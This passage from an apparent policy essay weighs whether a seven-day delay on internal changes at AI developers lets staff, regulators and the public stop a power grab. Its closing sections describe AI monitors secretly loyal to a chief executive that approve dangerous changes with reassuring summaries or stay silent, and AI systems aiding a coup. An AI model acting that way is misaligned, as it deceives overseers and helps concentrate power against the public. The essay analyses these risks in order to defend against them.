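The number of signers more than quadrupled in under two weeks, but Nolan reports that OpenAI secured its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". A week between the decision and the signature would have allowed some deliberation, though OpenAI's leaders might still have made the same deal.

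Google's employees had even less time, because Google signed a deal for classified military AI work about four to seven hours after their letter opposing it became public. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared at 4:10 p.m. UTC on April 27, shortly after noon in Washington. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) puts the signing at 4 p.m. that day, which could be Washington or California time. The signers of the letter had warned that if Google accepted classified work, harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*).

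The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had the most signatures but challenged the companies least. It came about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies welcomed the idea, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The letter is good evidence that employees of rival companies can agree on a text within days, but not that they can stop something their leaders want.

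Staff have sometimes changed their leaders' minds, but usually over a longer period than a delay would give them. In 2018, employees' objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew its work on Project Maven, a military project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, so the military could still have it done. In 2026, Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) begins its account on June 1, and the reversal became public around the end of September. Those four months of pressure are far longer than any delay a company would put on ordinary policy changes.

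#### South Korea in December 2024

People can act much faster when they already have a legal remedy and know how to use it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3. The constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members demand it. Soldiers went to the Assembly, but enough legislators got in, some by climbing fences, and at about 1:00 a.m. all 190 members present voted to end martial law. At about 4:30 a.m. Yoon announced that he would lift it.

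Yoon's declaration of martial law was public, and it was clear who could cancel it. An entry in a company's queue is harder to notice, and the people who notice it may have no authority to act. Yoon also relied on human soldiers, many of whom seemed reluctant to use force against legislators. Davidson and his co-authors worry about scenarios in which machines that simply follow orders might replace such soldiers.

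The South Korean case shows the value of agreeing on a remedy beforehand, though it can't show that advance notice helps, because martial law took effect immediately. Legislators already had a place to meet, a vote threshold to reach and a rule that bound the president. If an AI developer's staff had to invent all of this after spotting a dangerous change, they could easily use up the seven-day delay.

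### What staff and the public can withdraw

Blockchain timelocks protect depositors largely by giving them time to withdraw their money. The public has no deposit to withdraw from an AI developer. People who fear a coup can cancel their subscriptions, but the model still exists and is still a danger to them.

Employees can refuse to work, and for now their labour is very valuable. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the best researchers are extremely scarce and that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

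But a resignation mainly affects what a company can build next year, and a plotter may already have the model they need. It also removes someone who might object to the next change. Refusing a task is often better because the person stays at the company. An engineer can decline to build an unmonitored route to the model, and a reader can decline to confirm an entry. This works only if the plotter can't find another person, or an AI system, to do the task.

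The company's suppliers may have more leverage than its staff. If a developer runs its models on rented computers, the cloud provider could cut it off in minutes. But a provider is unlikely to cut off a large customer over a rumour, so somebody would need to show it convincing evidence before the delay ends.

Staff can also take the evidence to people outside the company:

- **The press** can publish within hours. Publicity is most useful against people who care about their reputations or still need allies. It doesn't always change a company's plans. Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) describes about a hundred people protesting in the rain outside Anthropic's offices on November 19, the day the company went public.
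- **A regulator or attorney general** can intervene on the public's behalf. In 2025, former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect the nonprofit's control over the company. Fortune reports their argument that the planned restructuring would breach a duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries, the public. Both officials later negotiated conditions, but this took months, and OpenAI had announced its plan publicly.
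- **A court** can sometimes order a company to hold off within days. The person who sues needs a legal right of their own and evidence they are free to use, and an employee who has seen a confidential entry may have neither. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the government within hours of its lawsuits, but they could only support a claim that belonged to Anthropic.

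A delay is useful to the public mainly if it gives someone with authority time to act on their behalf. A developer could give a regulator the right to request an extension. If the regulator could add two weeks by asking a question, a member of the public would only have to persuade one official within seven days that the change deserved a closer look. Extensions would also need a limit, or the regulator could hold up legitimate work indefinitely.

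### Retaliation against people who object

Objecting to a change is riskier for employees than for token holders, who usually can't lose their jobs over a vote. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from warning outsiders. The South China Morning Post article *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that they asked for protection from retaliation.

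The question came up again on October 1, 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI called it a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The researchers say OpenAI was still developing its policies during that investigation and that they followed its norms at the time. They also deny leaking information to the press.

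It is hard to tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, employees who don't know what they may tell outsiders will probably tell them less. Korbak and colleagues write that their former coworkers have become afraid to speak, and they ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Colleagues of the dismissed researchers may disagree about how widespread the fear is. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026), which describes disputes over unreleased models, draws on an Axios report that relied on more than two dozen anonymous sources.

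The law only partly protects staff who report a power grab. California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain safety staff who report dangers to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. A queued cut from two approvers to one might not meet either test, since it may be legal and has not hurt anyone yet. A court could take far longer than seven days to decide even a strong case, and by then the change would be in force.

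A company can do more by protecting objectors in advance. It could state in writing that readers may discuss any entry with named people outside the company. It could also require an outside body's consent before dismissing a reader or veto holder who has objected to a pending change. This requirement should cover suspensions too, because a week's leave would be enough to keep someone away from the queue.

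Other staff could object anonymously. The organizers of the February letter checked that signers worked where they said they did but let them keep their names private. A queue could use a similar system and display only the number of objections. Employees would learn during the delay whether their colleagues shared their doubts, and a chief executive could not easily present staff silence as support. An outside body should run the system, since employees are unlikely to trust a promise of anonymity from the managers they are criticizing.

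### Plotters and leaders can use the delay too

A plotter who knows about a seven-day delay can plan for it. A chief executive could request access a year early, for a reason that sounds harmless, and keep it until it became useful. Waiting helped the gang that robbed the Northampton bank and the thieves who stole from Drift. Permissions that expire make this harder, because the plotter has to rejoin the queue and give a reason each time. The plotter may still get the AI help that the rest of the plan depends on, but has to take a visible step first.

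The seven-day delay mainly gives extra time to people who did not know about the plan. Leaders could also use it to dismiss likely objectors, line up replacements or arrange favourable publicity, but they choose when to queue the change, so they could have done all of this beforehand.

The exception is a leader who can identify opponents only by their reactions to the entry. Letting people object anonymously helps counter this. Pausing the delay whenever the company suspends a reader or veto holder also helps, because the leader then gains nothing by removing them during the wait.

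Unequal access to AI is a more serious problem. Forethought estimates that an advanced AI system could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. At that speed, a seven-day delay gives a leader who already has such a system seven months to seven years of planning. If the objectors have only their own judgment and a weaker public model, the delay could favour the leader. The readers and veto holders therefore need a model about as capable as the best one the leaders can use, at least for examining the queue.

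### When AI does most of the work

OpenAI's staff succeeded in 2023 because the company could hardly function without them, but AI developers may not always depend so heavily on their staff. In research published in June 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code merged into its codebase, as Nolan reports. People still direct and review much of this work, so Anthropic couldn't necessarily do without them. But if AI systems eventually do the research as well, a chief executive might let 700 people resign and carry on. Strikes and refusals would then have little effect, and fewer people would be in a position to notice a dangerous change.

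A company should therefore set up the delay and its veto while it still depends on its staff, because they may not be able to insist on them later. It could also keep a minimum number of people reading the queue of pending changes, however much other work it automates. Reading the queue takes little time, so the company could hardly claim that it needed to automate this job to stay competitive.

AI systems could help the remaining humans. Davidson and his co-authors propose "AI whistleblowing", in which an AI system alerts independent people if someone asks it to help with a coup. An AI system reading the queue could also alert them to suspicious changes. It could check every entry against earlier ones within minutes and notice, for example, that four harmless-looking edits would together give one person unmonitored access.

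But whoever trains the AI reader may control what it reports. A model loyal to the chief executive, openly or secretly, could approve a dangerous entry with a reassuring summary. A model without that loyalty could also help the plotters by staying silent when it is unsure. Davidson told AXRP that a coup might need the loyalty of only about 10% of AI systems if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. The AI reader should therefore raise the alarm in doubtful cases, even if this causes some false alarms.

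Using AI readers from several developers would be safer, since one company's executives would find it hard to corrupt them all. Each reader could send its warnings directly to the outside readers and veto holders, bypassing the company's own systems. Removing or retraining an AI reader should require the same 30-day wait as removing a human one. The company could also add harmless test entries under the chief executive's name to check whether the AI readers treat the chief executive differently from an ordinary administrator.
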